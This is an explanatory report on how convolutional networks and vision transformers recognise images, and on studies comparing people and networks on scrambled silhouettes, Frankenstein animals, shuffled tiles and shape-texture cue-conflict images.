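# Image recognition under scrambled, partial and adversarially perturbed inputs

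## How an image recogniser turns pixels into a label

Image recognition is the task of naming what a picture shows. Since 2012 the best programs for it have been deep neural networks, which turn pixels into a label through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. A computer adjusts the constants in those steps, using a million or more labelled photographs, until the network gets most of the names right. These networks are very accurate on ordinary photographs but can behave oddly on altered ones. Some still name an object correctly after an experimenter has rearranged its parts so thoroughly that people no longer recognise it. A network can also give a wrong name after a change to the pixels too slight for people to notice. Both results depend on which patterns in an image determine the network's answer, so this section follows a photograph of a tabby cat from pixels to label.

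To a computer, a photograph is a grid of numbers. In the usual format, each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, each from 0 to 255 (Birchfield, 2026, *Introduction to Computer Vision*). An image 224 pixels on a side, a common input size, contains 150,528 numbers.

### Through a convolutional network

Convolutional networks dominated image recognition from 2012 until about 2020. VGG, which Simonyan and Zisserman described in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014), is among the easiest to follow because nearly all its layers do the same thing.

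The basic part of the network is a filter, a block of 27 weights that covers 3 × 3 pixels in all three colours. The network lays the filter over one corner of the cat photograph, multiplies each pixel value by the matching weight, adds up the products and writes the sum into a new grid. It then moves the filter along by one pixel and repeats the calculation with the same weights until it has covered the picture. This process is called convolution. A filter with positive weights on its left side and negative ones on its right gives large sums wherever brightness drops from left to right, so its output is a map of one kind of edge, such as the side of a stripe. The network then sets negative sums to zero. VGG's first layer has 64 filters and turns the photograph into 64 maps.

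The next layer runs its own filters over all 64 maps at once, so it can respond to combinations, such as two edges that meet in a corner. Each filter uses the same weights at every position, so one that responds to an ear on the left of the picture also responds to that ear on the right. Every few layers, a pooling step keeps only the largest value from each 2 × 2 square of a map. This halves the map's width and height and discards a little information about exact position. After five pooling steps, maps that began 224 positions wide are 7 wide.

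Each number in a deep map depends on a limited region of the photograph, called its receptive field. After one layer of 3 × 3 filters the field is 3 pixels wide, after two layers 5, and after three 7. Pooling speeds up this growth because one step in a pooled map spans two steps in the map below. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Araujo et al., 2019) gives the general rule that each layer adds its filter width minus one, multiplied by the step sizes of all the layers before it. In the 16-layer VGG, the field is 6, 16, 44, 100 and 212 pixels wide after the five successive pooling layers. A unit with a 16-pixel field can respond to a bit of fur, while a 44-pixel field might fit an ear and a 212-pixel field most of the cat. In ResNet-50, a 50-layer design from 2015 that many experiments use, the final field is 483 pixels wide, which is wider than the input.

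The nominal size of a receptive field is an upper limit on the area the network uses, which may be much smaller. A pixel at the centre of the field can influence the unit along many more paths through the layers than a pixel at the edge. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, proved that in simplified networks this influence falls away from the centre like a bell curve. The area with substantial influence grows only with the square root of the number of layers, while the nominal field grows in direct proportion to it, so deeper networks use a smaller fraction of the field. Training widens the area somewhat.

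VGG's last three layers combine the values from all positions, instead of sliding filters across them, and produce 1,000 scores, one for each class. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. It raises the constant e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. If there were only three classes, and "tabby" scored 5, "tiger cat" 3 and "toaster" 1, their probabilities would be about 87, 12 and 2 per cent. The probabilities of the listed classes always add up to one, so unless the list includes "nothing recognisable", even a picture of random noise gets a label, sometimes with a high probability.

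### Through a vision transformer

The vision transformer, which has since become the standard design, instead starts by cutting the picture into squares of 16 × 16 pixels, called patches (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020, *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*). (In this report, "tiles" are the pieces that an experimenter cuts and moves.) The cat photograph yields 196 patches, and a learned matrix converts each into a vector, a list of 768 numbers in the smallest model.

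The network adds a position code to each patch's vector. This code is another learned vector, and it marks one place in the grid. The codes are the network's only information about where each patch came from, so without them, an image of a cat with its patches rearranged would get exactly the same scores as the original image.

The attention step then mixes information between patches. The network computes a query, a key and a value vector from each patch's vector. To update a patch on the left ear, for example, it multiplies that patch's query, number by number, with the key of every patch in the picture and adds up the products for each key. After some scaling, softmax turns these sums into weights, and the patch's new vector is the weighted sum of all the values. If the right ear's key matches the left ear's query well, the right ear's value gets a large weight, however far apart the ears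 are. The smallest model runs twelve such operations in parallel in each of its twelve layers. One extra vector, which belongs to no patch, collects information from all the others, and a final layer turns it into class scores for softmax.

In a vision transformer, any patch can influence any other from the first layer on. Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured the reach of the attention weights and found that some attention heads in the lowest layers already draw on most of the image, while others focus on nearby patches. Convolution builds in the assumptions that neighbouring pixels belong together and that a pattern, such as an ear, means the same thing wherever it appears. A transformer has to learn most of this from data. When trained only on ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs, without strong regularisation, the transformers scored a few percentage points below ResNets of similar size,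 but they matched or beat the ResNets when trained on 14 to 300 million images.

CLIP and similar vision-language models have an image network and a text network, trained together on pictures and their captions. A photograph of a cat and the words "a photo of a cat" end up with similar vectors, so any list of names can serve as the classes. More recent vision-language models pass the image vectors to a large language model, which can answer questions about the picture in sentences.

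### Training, ImageNet and the score

The weights start out random. In training, a program feeds the network a batch of labelled photographs and computes a loss for each, usually the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave the correct label. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. The program then works out which direction of change in each weight would lower the loss, and shifts the weight slightly that way. Simonyan and Zisserman used batches of 256 and went through the training set 74 times, which took two to three weeks on four graphics processors. The loss contains no information about why a label is right, so training can strengthen any pattern that raises the probability of "tabby" on tabby photographs, including fur, ears, or the sofa on which cats tend to lie.

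Most of the networks in question learned from the subset of ImageNet that Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues describe in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). It has 1,000 classes, 1,281,167 training photographs and 50,000 more for validation, collected from Flickr and search engines and checked by paid online workers. Some classes are much narrower than others; 120 of them are dog breeds. Each photograph has only one label even when it shows several things, so a network that answers "apple" for a picture labelled "strawberry" would be marked wrong even if the picture contains both. The organisers therefore let each program submit five labels and counted it correct if any of them matched, a measure called top-five accuracy. Top-one accuracy counts only the highest-scoring label.

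Wichmann and Geirhos (2023) report in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* that the contest's best top-five error fell from 25.8 per cent in 2011 to 16.4 per cent in 2012, when the convolutional network AlexNet won. The contest no longer runs, but by the time of their review the best networks had brought the error below 1 per cent. The human error rate usually compared with these figures is 5.1 per cent. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) explains that it comes from an annotator who had trained on the validation images and worked with 13 example pictures beside each class name. The main human errors were confusing fine-grained classes and not realising that a class existed, which have little to do with failing to recognise an everyday object such as a dog.

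All these scores are in-distribution, meaning that the test photographs were selected in the same way and from the same sources as the training photographs. An out-of-distribution input differs from the training images in a way that affects the network's predictions, though the difference may look small to a person. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018), Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on images with salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white. They then tested it on images with uniform noise, which shifts every pixel by a random amount. The two kinds of noise look much alike to people, but the network's accuracy fell to chance. A network of the same design that was trained on uniform noise recognised such images better than human observers did. Whether an image is out-of-distribution therefore depends on which images the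 network was trained on.

### Texture, local shape and configuration

Several kinds of evidence show that the tabby cat is a cat. Texture is repeating fine surface detail, such as the cat's striped coat, whose statistics stay the same when its elements move about. If you cut a square of the coat into pieces and swap them around, it still looks like tabby fur. Local shape is the form of a part or of a short stretch of contour, such as the triangle of an ear or the curve of a paw. Configuration is the arrangement of the parts, with the ears on top of the head, the eyes below them, and the tail at the far end of the body. A picture with the paws above the ears and the tail between the eyes could keep all of the cat's texture and local shapes but none of its configuration. Texture and local shape are called local features because a small region of the image is enough to detect them.

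The word "shape" is ambiguous in this literature. Wichmann and Geirhos use "a bias towards shape" to mean a bias towards global shape, the form of the whole object. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, use "shape" for both the outline of the object and the form of its parts. A network that relied on ears and paws, wherever they were in the image, would depend on shape in this broader sense while entirely ignoring configuration, the way the parts are arranged. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) measured sensitivity to configuration in 86 networks and found that the networks' positions on the usual shape-versus-texture scale did not fully explain it, which suggests that the distinction matters in practice.

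### Three ways to alter the picture

Rearranging the parts of an image is one way to find out which evidence a network uses. In the most common version, tile shuffling, an experimenter cuts a photograph into a grid of square tiles and puts them back in random order. This preserves everything inside each tile, including texture, but it destroys the overall arrangement, breaks contours at the tile borders and creates false edges along the seams. Whether local shape survives depends on tile size. On a 224-pixel image, a 3 × 3 grid gives tiles about 75 pixels wide, which can hold a whole ear, while a 6 × 6 grid gives tiles of about 37 pixels, which may slice the ear in two. Burgert and colleagues therefore use the coarse grid to suppress global shape and the fine one to suppress local shape. When they checked the fine grid on 800 photographs, a combined score for fine detail stayed at 100 per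 cent of its original value, while one for edge structure fell to 18 per cent. The drop in the edge score probably overstates the damage to local shape, because the edge measures compare the original and shuffled images place by place, so an ear that moves intact to another corner is counted as lost.

Removing parts of an image, by contrast, leaves the rest where it was. A grey square over the cat's head hides the ears, the eyes and every spatial relation involving them, but the coat, the paws and their arrangement remain. The cover also adds its own edges and surface, so a black square and a cushion that hide the same area may have different effects.

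Finally, an experimenter can leave every part in place and change the pixel values so slightly that the texture, local shapes and configuration look the same to a person. Wichmann and Geirhos show a photograph of bananas that a ResNet-50 labels as an African crocodile after each pixel value was changed by at most 1 per cent of its range, about two and a half steps out of 255. These changes are called an adversarial perturbation because an algorithm chose them to produce that wrong label.

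### How experimenters test people

How networks compare with people also depends on how the people were tested. Most studies show each image only briefly. Geirhos and colleagues showed each one for 200 milliseconds, followed immediately by 200 milliseconds of visual noise. This noise, called a mask, limits feedback between brain areas, which makes the comparison fairer with networks that run only once from input to output. Exposure times vary considerably. *Comparing supervised learning dynamics* (2024) used 300 milliseconds, while *Deep Networks Can Resemble Human Feed-forward Vision in Invariant Object Recognition* (2015) used 25, followed by a 25-millisecond blank and then the mask. A person who fails to recognise an image at 25 milliseconds might well succeed with more time.

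The score also depends on how people are asked to answer. In free naming, people give whatever name comes to mind, and the experimenter has to decide whether "kitten" counts as "cat". In a forced choice, they pick from a fixed list, and lucky guesses raise the score. Suppose someone recognises 40 per cent of the images and guesses at random on the rest. They would score about 40 per cent in free naming, about 44 per cent with Geirhos and colleagues' list of 16 categories, and 60 per cent with a list of three.

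The 16 categories are everyday ones such as dog, car and chair, because few people can tell ImageNet's breeds apart. To get a network's answer in the same categories, Geirhos and colleagues add up its softmax probabilities for all the ImageNet classes in each category and take the category with the highest total, so a network that confuses two breeds of dog is still marked correct. Burgert and colleagues modified this procedure by giving people a "not clear" button and counting a network as correct only if the right category's total exceeded 0.5, although taking the highest category gave nearly the same pattern of results. They also replaced the picture icons on the answer buttons of earlier experiments with written names, arguing that a silhouette icon may nudge an unsure person towards answering by shape.

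## Scrambled silhouettes that a network names and people do not

A photograph contains texture, local shape and configuration together, so we can't tell from a correct label which of them the network used. In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) tried to separate them by removing the normal texture and then altering the remaining shape. Their paper is the origin of the claim that a network can name an object after its parts are rearranged, when most people no longer can.

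By contrast, the earlier paper *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity* (Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck, 2016) reported that networks trained only to name objects in photographs become sensitive to shape and can account for human judgements about it. The networks correctly named about 40 per cent of plain silhouettes, which would be hard to do without using shape. But a network could get that score from the parts alone, however they were arranged.

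### Four tests without the usual texture

Baker and colleagues tested AlexNet and the 19-layer VGG-19, both trained on ImageNet. For the first experiment, they filled 40 silhouettes with the surface of some other object, such as a camel with a zebra's stripes or a teapot with the dimples of a golf ball. VGG-19's top label matched the shape in 5 pictures, the texture in 4, and neither in the rest. It labelled an aeroplane covered in otter fur a hatchet. Shape counted for more with man-made objects than with animals, as the network gave the shape's label a higher probability than the texture's for 14 of the 20 man-made objects but only 3 of the 20 animals. *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, a later paper from the same line of research, summarises these results by saying that the networks "classified based on texture". The original counts are less clear-cut,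 since the texture's label had the higher probability in only 23 of the 40 pictures.

The next test used photographs of 20 glass figurines, which have a real object's shape but the wrong surface. Neither network's first choice was right for any of them. VGG-19 had the right label in its top five for two figurines, a grand piano and a great white shark, while AlexNet had it for none. VGG-19 labelled a glass goose as a web site and a glass otter as an oxygen mask. It also missed all five of the additional glass pianos the experimenters tried, so its success with the first piano probably depended on some detail of that photograph.

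Outline drawings have no surface that could cause errors, but the results were just as poor. Out of 40 outlines that people named easily, VGG-19 had the right label in its top five for two and AlexNet for one. "Envelope" appeared in VGG-19's top five for 19 of the 40, perhaps because envelopes in photographs are also white with thin dark lines.

The networks did much better on solid black silhouettes. VGG-19 had the right label in its top five for 20 out of 40, and AlexNet for 15. When the experimenters reduced the same 40 silhouettes to outlines, VGG-19 managed only three. Its score also fell when the colours changed, to seven with white figures on black and nine with red figures on white. It recognised a cannon in black, but when the cannon was red, its top five labels included "fire engine" instead. Still, the black silhouettes all had the same surface, so VGG-19 could only have distinguished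 them by their contours, though it was unclear what information it took from them.

### The local contour feature hypothesis

Baker and colleagues proposed the local contour feature hypothesis, which holds that the network detects short stretches of contour, such as the claw of a hammer or the curve of a French horn, but not how they fit together. A filter that responds to a few edge directions close together is enough to detect a claw. VGG's design could support more than this, because its last layers draw on the whole picture. The hypothesis therefore concerns what the network learned from ImageNet and leaves open what a convolutional network could learn from other pictures.

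The idea came from the network's mistakes. In one silhouette, the artist had simplified a bear's outline to mostly straight lines. People see a bear at once, much as they recognise Attneave's cat, a classic drawing made of straight segments. VGG-19 gave "black bear" a probability of 0.03 per cent, and its top five labels included "warplane", "stretcher" and "studio couch". None of these looks like a bear overall, but they have straight edges, which real bears lack. The network labelled a porcupine as a bald eagle, with "vulture" and "ostrich" among the runners-up, probably because the spines along its back look like feathers. For the glass shark, it ranked "warplane", "hammerhead" and "airliner" above the correct label, and a shark's fins do look like wings.

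The hypothesis would also explain why man-made objects did better than animals. Many tools and instruments have a part that no other object has, while four-legged animals have similar parts and differ more in proportions, such as neck length relative to the body.

These explanations of the errors were made after the fact, and some are more convincing than others. Besides similar fins, a shark and an aeroplane both have a long body with a projection on each side and a tail at the end, and a hammerhead is a kind of shark. A network that used a crude version of the overall arrangement might therefore make the same mistakes, though the bear and the porcupine are harder to explain this way. The fifth experiment was meant to test the two explanations properly by changing the local contours and the arrangement separately.

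### Moving the parts and roughening the edge

The fifth experiment used six black silhouettes: a camel, a hammer, a microphone, a warplane, a shirt and a violin. VGG-19's top five labels included the right one for all of them. In the first half of the experiment, Baker and colleagues cut up each silhouette and rearranged the parts, which radically changed the overall shape but kept most of the local edges. VGG-19's top five still included the right label for all but the shirt, which it labelled "sweatshirt", "suit" and "bulletproof vest".

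Ten students at the University of California, Los Angeles, saw the six scrambled silhouettes mixed in with 24 intact silhouettes of other objects. They saw each picture for one second and wrote down what it showed, then repeated the test without a time limit. In the one-second test, they named about 97 per cent of the intact objects and 28 per cent of the scrambled ones. Without a time limit, they named 37 per cent of the scrambled ones. The text of the paper gives the one-second figure for scrambled objects as 23.33 per cent, a difference of three answers out of 60. But its results for the individual objects average 28.3 per cent, which agrees with the abstract.

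For the second half, the experimenters left the parts of the same six silhouettes in place but gave the edges a sawtooth pattern. VGG-19 did not rank the right label in its top five for any of them, and ranked it about 96th on average. Ten other students named 92 per cent of the jagged silhouettes in one second and 97 per cent with unlimited time. The table gives the share of students who named each object.

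| Object | Scrambled, 1 second | Scrambled, no limit | Jagged, 1 second | Jagged, no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camel | 40% | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| Hammer | 10% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Microphone | 40% | 30% | 90% | 100% |
| Warplane | 20% | 20% | 90% | 90% |
| Shirt | 20% | 30% | 100% | 100% |
| Violin | 40% | 80% | 70% | 90% |
| Average | 28% | 37% | 92% | 97% |

The contrast is large and runs in opposite directions for the students and the network, which is why the experiment became well known. But it used only six handmade pictures, too few to estimate a success rate precisely. Even if they were a random sample, five right out of six would be compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 36 and 99 per cent. The students' average also hides big differences between objects. Nobody with unlimited time recognised the scrambled hammer, but eight out of ten recognised the scrambled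 violin, so people can sometimes name scrambled objects.

The experimenters chose only silhouettes that VGG-19 already recognised, so the six were not a random sample. This was reasonable, because scrambling a picture cannot show a loss of recognition if the network already fails on the intact version. But VGG-19 failed on half of the 40 silhouettes in the earlier test, and the ones it recognises may well be those with the most distinctive parts. The result shows that the parts are enough for VGG-19 to recognise some objects, but it does not establish how often this holds for others.

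The scoring also favoured the network on the scrambled pictures. VGG-19 had five tries from a list of 1,000 labels that always included the right one, while the students gave one answer with no list. Some students may have recognised more than their scores suggest. One wrote of the scrambled violin, "I see some pieces of a broken guitar", and every student remarked that the scrambled pictures were not real examples of the objects. VGG-19 could only give the label of a whole object, not an answer like "pieces of a violin". The students might have scored closer to the network if they had had to choose from a list. The jagged pictures do not have this problem, because the network failed on them with five tries and the students succeeded with one.

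Scrambling did affect VGG-19 somewhat. The probability of the right label was on average 2.26 times as high for the intact silhouettes as for the scrambled ones. That could mean the arrangement played some part, but Baker and colleagues acknowledge that cutting up a silhouette unavoidably damages some local contours too. The jagged edge had a far larger effect, with a ratio of almost 59.

However, the sawtooth pattern appears to add local evidence as well as remove it. VGG-19's answers to the jagged silhouettes often included poodles, curly-coated retrievers and Scotch terriers, so the teeth apparently served as evidence of curly fur. A network that gave some weight to overall shape could still give these answers if the evidence for fur outweighed it. The experiment therefore shows that local contour dominated in VGG-19, but it does not by itself justify the paper's stronger conclusion that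 such networks have no access to global shape.

### Frankenstein animals

Baker and James Elder of York University in Toronto followed this up in *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape perception* (2022). They used many more pictures, which were animal silhouettes, and changed the arrangement less drastically. In *MindSet* (2024), Biscione, Montero and colleagues took a set of silhouettes from this work for a collection of vision tests. The set has nine ImageNet classes with 40 silhouettes in each.

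Baker and Elder showed people and networks the animals in three versions. The first was the whole silhouette. For the second, the fragmented version, they cut the silhouette in half horizontally and moved the halves apart. For the third, which they called a Frankenstein, they flipped the top half left to right and rejoined it to the bottom half so that the edges met. A wolf in profile might then have its head above its hind legs. Unlike the scrambled silhouettes of 2018, a Frankenstein is still one closed shape, and almost every stretch of its contour comes from the original animal or its mirror image.

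*Shape-selective processing in deep networks* (Jarvers and Neumann, 2023) reviews the results. Both people and networks did worse on the fragmented animals, where the cut adds a long straight edge that no animal has. People also did worse on the Frankensteins, a drop that Biscione and colleagues describe as large, but the networks did as well on them as on the whole animals.

Baker and Elder also showed every version upside down, which lowered accuracy for both people and networks. People's accuracy fell less on the Frankensteins than on the whole animals, while the networks' accuracy fell equally on both. The result for people makes sense if turning an animal upside down hurts recognition partly by disrupting its familiar arrangement, which a Frankenstein has already lost.

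This is better evidence than the six silhouettes, because there is no sawtooth pattern to suggest fur and the pictures are animals, which differ more in proportions than in distinctive parts. But the Frankenstein method can leave much of a shape's arrangement unchanged. Flipping the top half of a symmetrical shape has no effect, so a frog seen from above would look the same, and a bear facing the viewer nearly the same. Even in profile, each half keeps its internal arrangement and the head stays above the legs. The network has probably also been trained on mirrored animals, because ImageNet training commonly includes random left-right flips. A network could therefore use the position of the ears relative to the muzzle, for example, and still score the same on both versions.

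But people's accuracy did fall on the same pictures, so the flip must have disrupted something that people use and these networks did not, at least for many of the animals. Symmetrical shapes would weaken the effect in both people and networks, and could hide a small effect in the networks.

### Attempts to make networks use the arrangement

The 2022 study included several networks that one might expect to do better. CORnet is modelled on the brain's visual system and passes signals through the same layers repeatedly. One ResNet had trained on ImageNet pictures repainted in random styles, so that texture no longer predicted the class. The study also included vision transformers, whose attention steps can link distant parts of a picture. Jarvers and Neumann report the same result for all of them. So training that makes a network rely less on texture may only make it rely more on local shape.

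The title of York University's 2022 press release on the study, *Even smartest AI models don't match human visual processing*, was too broad. The networks in the study had been trained on ImageNet, and *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* has since found that some transformers trained either without labels or on captions are strongly sensitive to configuration.

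In 2020, Baker and other colleagues tried more directly to teach networks global shape, in an experiment that Jarvers and Neumann also describe. The experimenters took networks already trained on ImageNet and trained them further to tell circles from squares. When shown large circles made of small corners and large squares made of small half-circles, the networks went by the small elements and called the circles squares. After training on circles and squares made of many different elements, such as crosses and tildes, they went by the large shape instead.

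Two further tests suggested that the networks had not learned to recognize overall shape, despite this apparent success. When the shapes consisted of short lines pointing in random directions, the networks' answers were mostly random. When the experimenters broke the circles and squares into fragments, the networks gave the same answers as for the whole ones. They had apparently learned to detect whether the direction of the contour stays constant, as along the side of a square, or changes gradually, as around a circle, which is still a local feature, though a larger one.

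Newer networks have had trouble with related tests. Biscione and colleagues tested 15, including ResNets, ConvNeXts (a more recent convolutional design) and vision transformers, some of them trained on large collections of captioned images. One test compared the networks' internal responses to changes in how an object's parts related to each other with their responses to changes that moved the parts but kept those relations. People notice the first kind of change more easily, but the networks did not show this sensitivity. On pictures that only shape can identify, such as line drawings made of dots, people scored over 90 per cent, and the networks scored far lower even with five tries. Networks could do poorly on such pictures for reasons other than failing to use the arrangement of parts, so the first test is more relevant here.

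### From silhouettes back to photographs

Farahat, Effenberger and Vinck (2023) note that studies disagree about whether convolutional networks rely on local features or on a representation of the whole object. Part of the reason may be that silhouettes are out-of-distribution inputs for a network trained on photographs. As Jarvers and Neumann point out, a network might use both local and global shape in photographs, while only the local features still work in silhouettes. Its answers to silhouettes would then be weak evidence of how it recognises objects in photographs. Baker and colleagues had warned of a similar problem in 2018. They ran several different tests because a network might contain information about shape that other cues normally outweigh.

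Jarvers and Neumann tried to connect the two kinds of picture by making silhouettes automatically from 685 photographs, each of a single, fully visible object. They also made a Frankenstein version of each silhouette, this time by flipping the lower half, and a serrated version with random noise along the edge. They tested eight networks, counting only each network's first choice.

All eight networks did much worse on the silhouettes than on the photographs. AlexNet and VGG-19 beat chance on the plain silhouettes and the Frankensteins but not on the serrated ones, as the local contour feature hypothesis predicts. But ResNet-50, the ResNet trained on repainted pictures, CORnet, a vision transformer and the older convolutional network GoogLeNet beat chance on all three. So the complete failure on jagged edges found in 2018 does not hold for every network trained on ImageNet.

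Jarvers and Neumann also measured how much a given layer's responses differed between the two photographs in each pair, did the same for the matching pairs of silhouettes, and checked whether the two sets of differences agreed. In the ResNets and CORnet, even the serrated silhouettes showed some agreement in the later layers, though in some cases it disappeared for a stage before the final one. They concluded that these networks are weakly sensitive to global shape, while purely feed-forward networks such as VGG-19 are not.

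That conclusion may go too far. The noise covered a band about five pixels wide in pictures 244 pixels across, so it would spoil the fine detail of an ear or a leg but leave its general shape. A network that detected whole ears and legs, wherever they were, could still beat chance on the serrated silhouettes without using the arrangement of the parts. Testing this on familiar images requires rearranging the photographs, as experiments with shuffled tiles do.

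## Photographs cut into shuffled tiles, and the dispute over texture

Shuffling the tiles of a photograph moves its texture around but leaves it mostly intact, so a network that identifies objects by texture should do almost as well on the shuffled version. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues, 2018) tested people and convolutional networks on pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, and found that people went by shape and the networks by texture. This soon became the standard account of how the two differ, and most later work either builds on it or disputes it.

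### A cat with elephant skin

Geirhos and colleagues started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 everyday categories, and 48 pictures of textures, three for each category. For animals, the texture was usually a close-up of skin or fur. Many man-made objects have no distinctive surface texture, so a bottle texture, for example, was a photograph of many bottles side by side. All four networks in the experiment named all of these pictures correctly.

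Style transfer was then used to combine a photograph of a cat with the texture of elephant skin. The technique adjusts the pixels of a new picture until a trained network responds to it in the required way. At each position, the network's deep filters must respond much as they do to the cat photograph, which preserves the cat's shape. Across the whole picture, each pair of filters must be active together about as much as in the picture of elephant skin. These pairwise totals, called a Gram matrix, do not record position, so they can capture wrinkled grey skin but not the outline of an elephant. The result looks to most people like a cat with elephant skin, but ResNet-50 labelled it "Indian elephant" with a probability of 63.9 per cent, and its top three labels included no kind of cat.

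The experimenters made 1,280 of these cue-conflict images and showed them to ten people for 200 milliseconds each. The people clicked on one of 16 category icons, and the instructions said that there was no right or wrong answer. Leaving out 80 images whose shape and texture came from the same category, the experimenters counted how often each answer matched the shape and how often it matched the texture. Shape bias is the first count divided by the sum of the two:

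shape bias = shape answers ÷ (shape answers + texture answers)

The human participants had a shape bias of 95.9 per cent, compared with 42.9 per cent for AlexNet, 31.2 for GoogLeNet, 22.1 for ResNet-50 and 17.2 for VGG-16. A ResNet-101 trained on Open Images, another large collection, was also biased towards texture, so the bias was not specific to ImageNet.

In one control experiment, ten other people chose the shape more often despite instructions to ignore it and click on the texture. In another, the experimenters pasted textures into silhouettes on a white background, much as Baker and colleagues had done with their zebra-striped camel. People again favoured shape, but the networks' preference for texture was weaker than before.

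### Training on repainted photographs

If texture predicts ImageNet labels well enough, training puts little pressure on a network to learn anything else. Geirhos and colleagues tested this explanation by re-rendering every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting. In the resulting dataset, Stylized-ImageNet, a lemur might have the brushwork of a seascape, so its texture no longer predicts the label.

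An ordinary ResNet-50 had the right label in its top five for only 16.4 per cent of the repainted photographs. After training on them, the same design reached 79.0 per cent, and 82.6 per cent on ordinary photographs, which were not used at this stage of training. Its shape bias rose from 22 to 81 per cent. Small local patterns were much less useful for classifying the repainted photographs. A variant of ResNet-50 whose units cover at most 9 × 9 pixels scored 70.0 per cent on ImageNet, but only 10.0 per cent when trained and tested on the repainted version.

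The preference for texture therefore comes from the training pictures, not from convolution itself. Training on both collections together also made the network more accurate on pictures with noise, fog and most other kinds of damage, which Geirhos and colleagues attributed to its use of shape. That explanation is less secure, because Burgert and colleagues cite later work in which stylised training improved robustness independently of shape bias. A high shape bias also does not show that a network uses the arrangement of parts, since the network trained on repainted pictures in Baker and Elder's study did as well on Frankenstein animals as on whole ones.

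### What in ordinary training favours texture

In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), Hermann, Chen and Kornblith looked for the cause of texture bias in ordinary training. They first checked whether texture is easier than shape for a convolutional network to learn. Their cleanest test used large letters built out of small copies of another letter, such as an H made of little Es. AlexNet and ResNet-50 learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones, and AlexNet needed fewer examples and less training to learn the large letter.

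A more likely cause is random cropping. Standard ImageNet training cuts a random rectangle out of each photograph, sometimes as little as 8 per cent of its area, and enlarges it to full size. A crop that small may show only a tabby cat's flank, but the network is still trained to label it "tabby". When Hermann and colleagues trained on the centre of each photograph instead, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5 to 28.4 per cent, and it also rose in the other three networks they tested.

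Other changes added to the effect. With random crops of at least 64 per cent of the photograph, distorted colours, blur, noise and longer training, ResNet-50 reached a shape bias of 62.2 per cent without being trained on any paintings. Shape answers rose from 11.7 to 38.3 per cent of all answers, while texture answers fell from 48.4 to 23.3 per cent. But accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs, the test that most developers cared about, fell from 76.6 to 71.1 per cent.

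The network's design mattered less. Replacing the convolutions in a ResNet-50 with attention over small neighbourhoods changed the shape bias only slightly, from 23.2 to 20.2 per cent. CORnet-S, a network modelled on the brain's visual system, scored 20.3 per cent.

Even the texture-biased networks contained information about shape. Hermann and colleagues froze AlexNet and trained a simple classifier on the output of its last convolutional layer. The classifier could name the shape in 77.9 per cent of the cue-conflict images and the texture in 65.6 per cent. In ResNet-50, just before the final pooling step, the figures were 66.2 per cent for shape and 80.9 per cent for texture. The shape score dropped in the layers that followed, so these networks appear to lose much of the shape information only when they turn their responses into a label. This test could not show whether that information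 concerned the whole outline or just parts such as ears and handles.

### Changing the answer with a prompt

In a vision-language model, the wording of the question can also shift the balance between shape and texture. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024), Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues gave the cue-conflict images to a range of models from 2023 and early 2024, including GPT-4V and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which newer models have since overtaken. When the models had to choose from the 16 categories, their shape bias ranged from 52.9 to 73.8 per cent, far above ResNet-50's but well below people's. Many of the models used an image network from CLIP, which had a shape bias of about 60 per cent on its own.

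Prompts that mentioned texture or shape had a limited effect on the answers. The largest range came from a search in which a language model repeatedly rewrote the prompt, using the score from each version. The best prompts moved the shape bias of one model, InternVL-Chat 1.1, as low as 49 per cent and as high as 72 per cent, with little change in accuracy. The search used the test images, so the prompts may not work as well on new pictures. Instructions had a limited effect on people too. Geirhos's team told participants to ignore shape, and Gavrikov and colleagues put those participants' shape bias at about 70 per cent.

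Only the words had changed, so the image vectors must have contained evidence for both answers. Yet in the three models whose probabilities Gavrikov and colleagues could examine, the language model assigned almost all of the probability to a single category. In one of them, the shape and texture categories were the two most probable for only 17.7 per cent of the images. A model can therefore have a shape bias of 60 per cent by classifying some images firmly by shape and others firmly by texture, without weighing the two evenly on any of them.

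### Objections to the cue-conflict images

Burgert and colleagues argue that the cue-conflict images do not separate shape from texture well enough to support the usual conclusion. Style transfer carries over more than texture. The "texture" of a clock picture includes dials, curved rims and the clocks' colours, so a network that answers "clock" may be responding to local shape or colour. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found evidence for this in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*. Across many networks, success on the texture cue correlated somewhat with success on pictures that contain only shape. Success on the shape cue correlated mainly with success on edge drawings and hardly with success on silhouettes, so even the "shape" in these images seems to be mostly local.

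Style transfer also covers the background with texture. The elephant skin fills the whole picture while the cat's shape occupies only part of it, so a network that adds up local evidence from every position will collect more for the elephant. In the silhouettes filled with texture, the texture stopped at the outline and the networks' bias toward it was weaker, which fits this objection. But the silhouettes also had an unusually crisp outline on plain white, which may itself have made the networks rely more on shape.

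Burgert and colleagues object that the silhouette icons nudge unsure people towards shape. This matters more if people were often unsure, and they probably were. Kim and colleagues asked 88 people to name the shapes or textures in cue-conflict images, and measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.73 for shape but only 0.29 for texture. Some of the 95.9 per cent may therefore come from textures that people could not name, rather than ones they recognised but did not choose.

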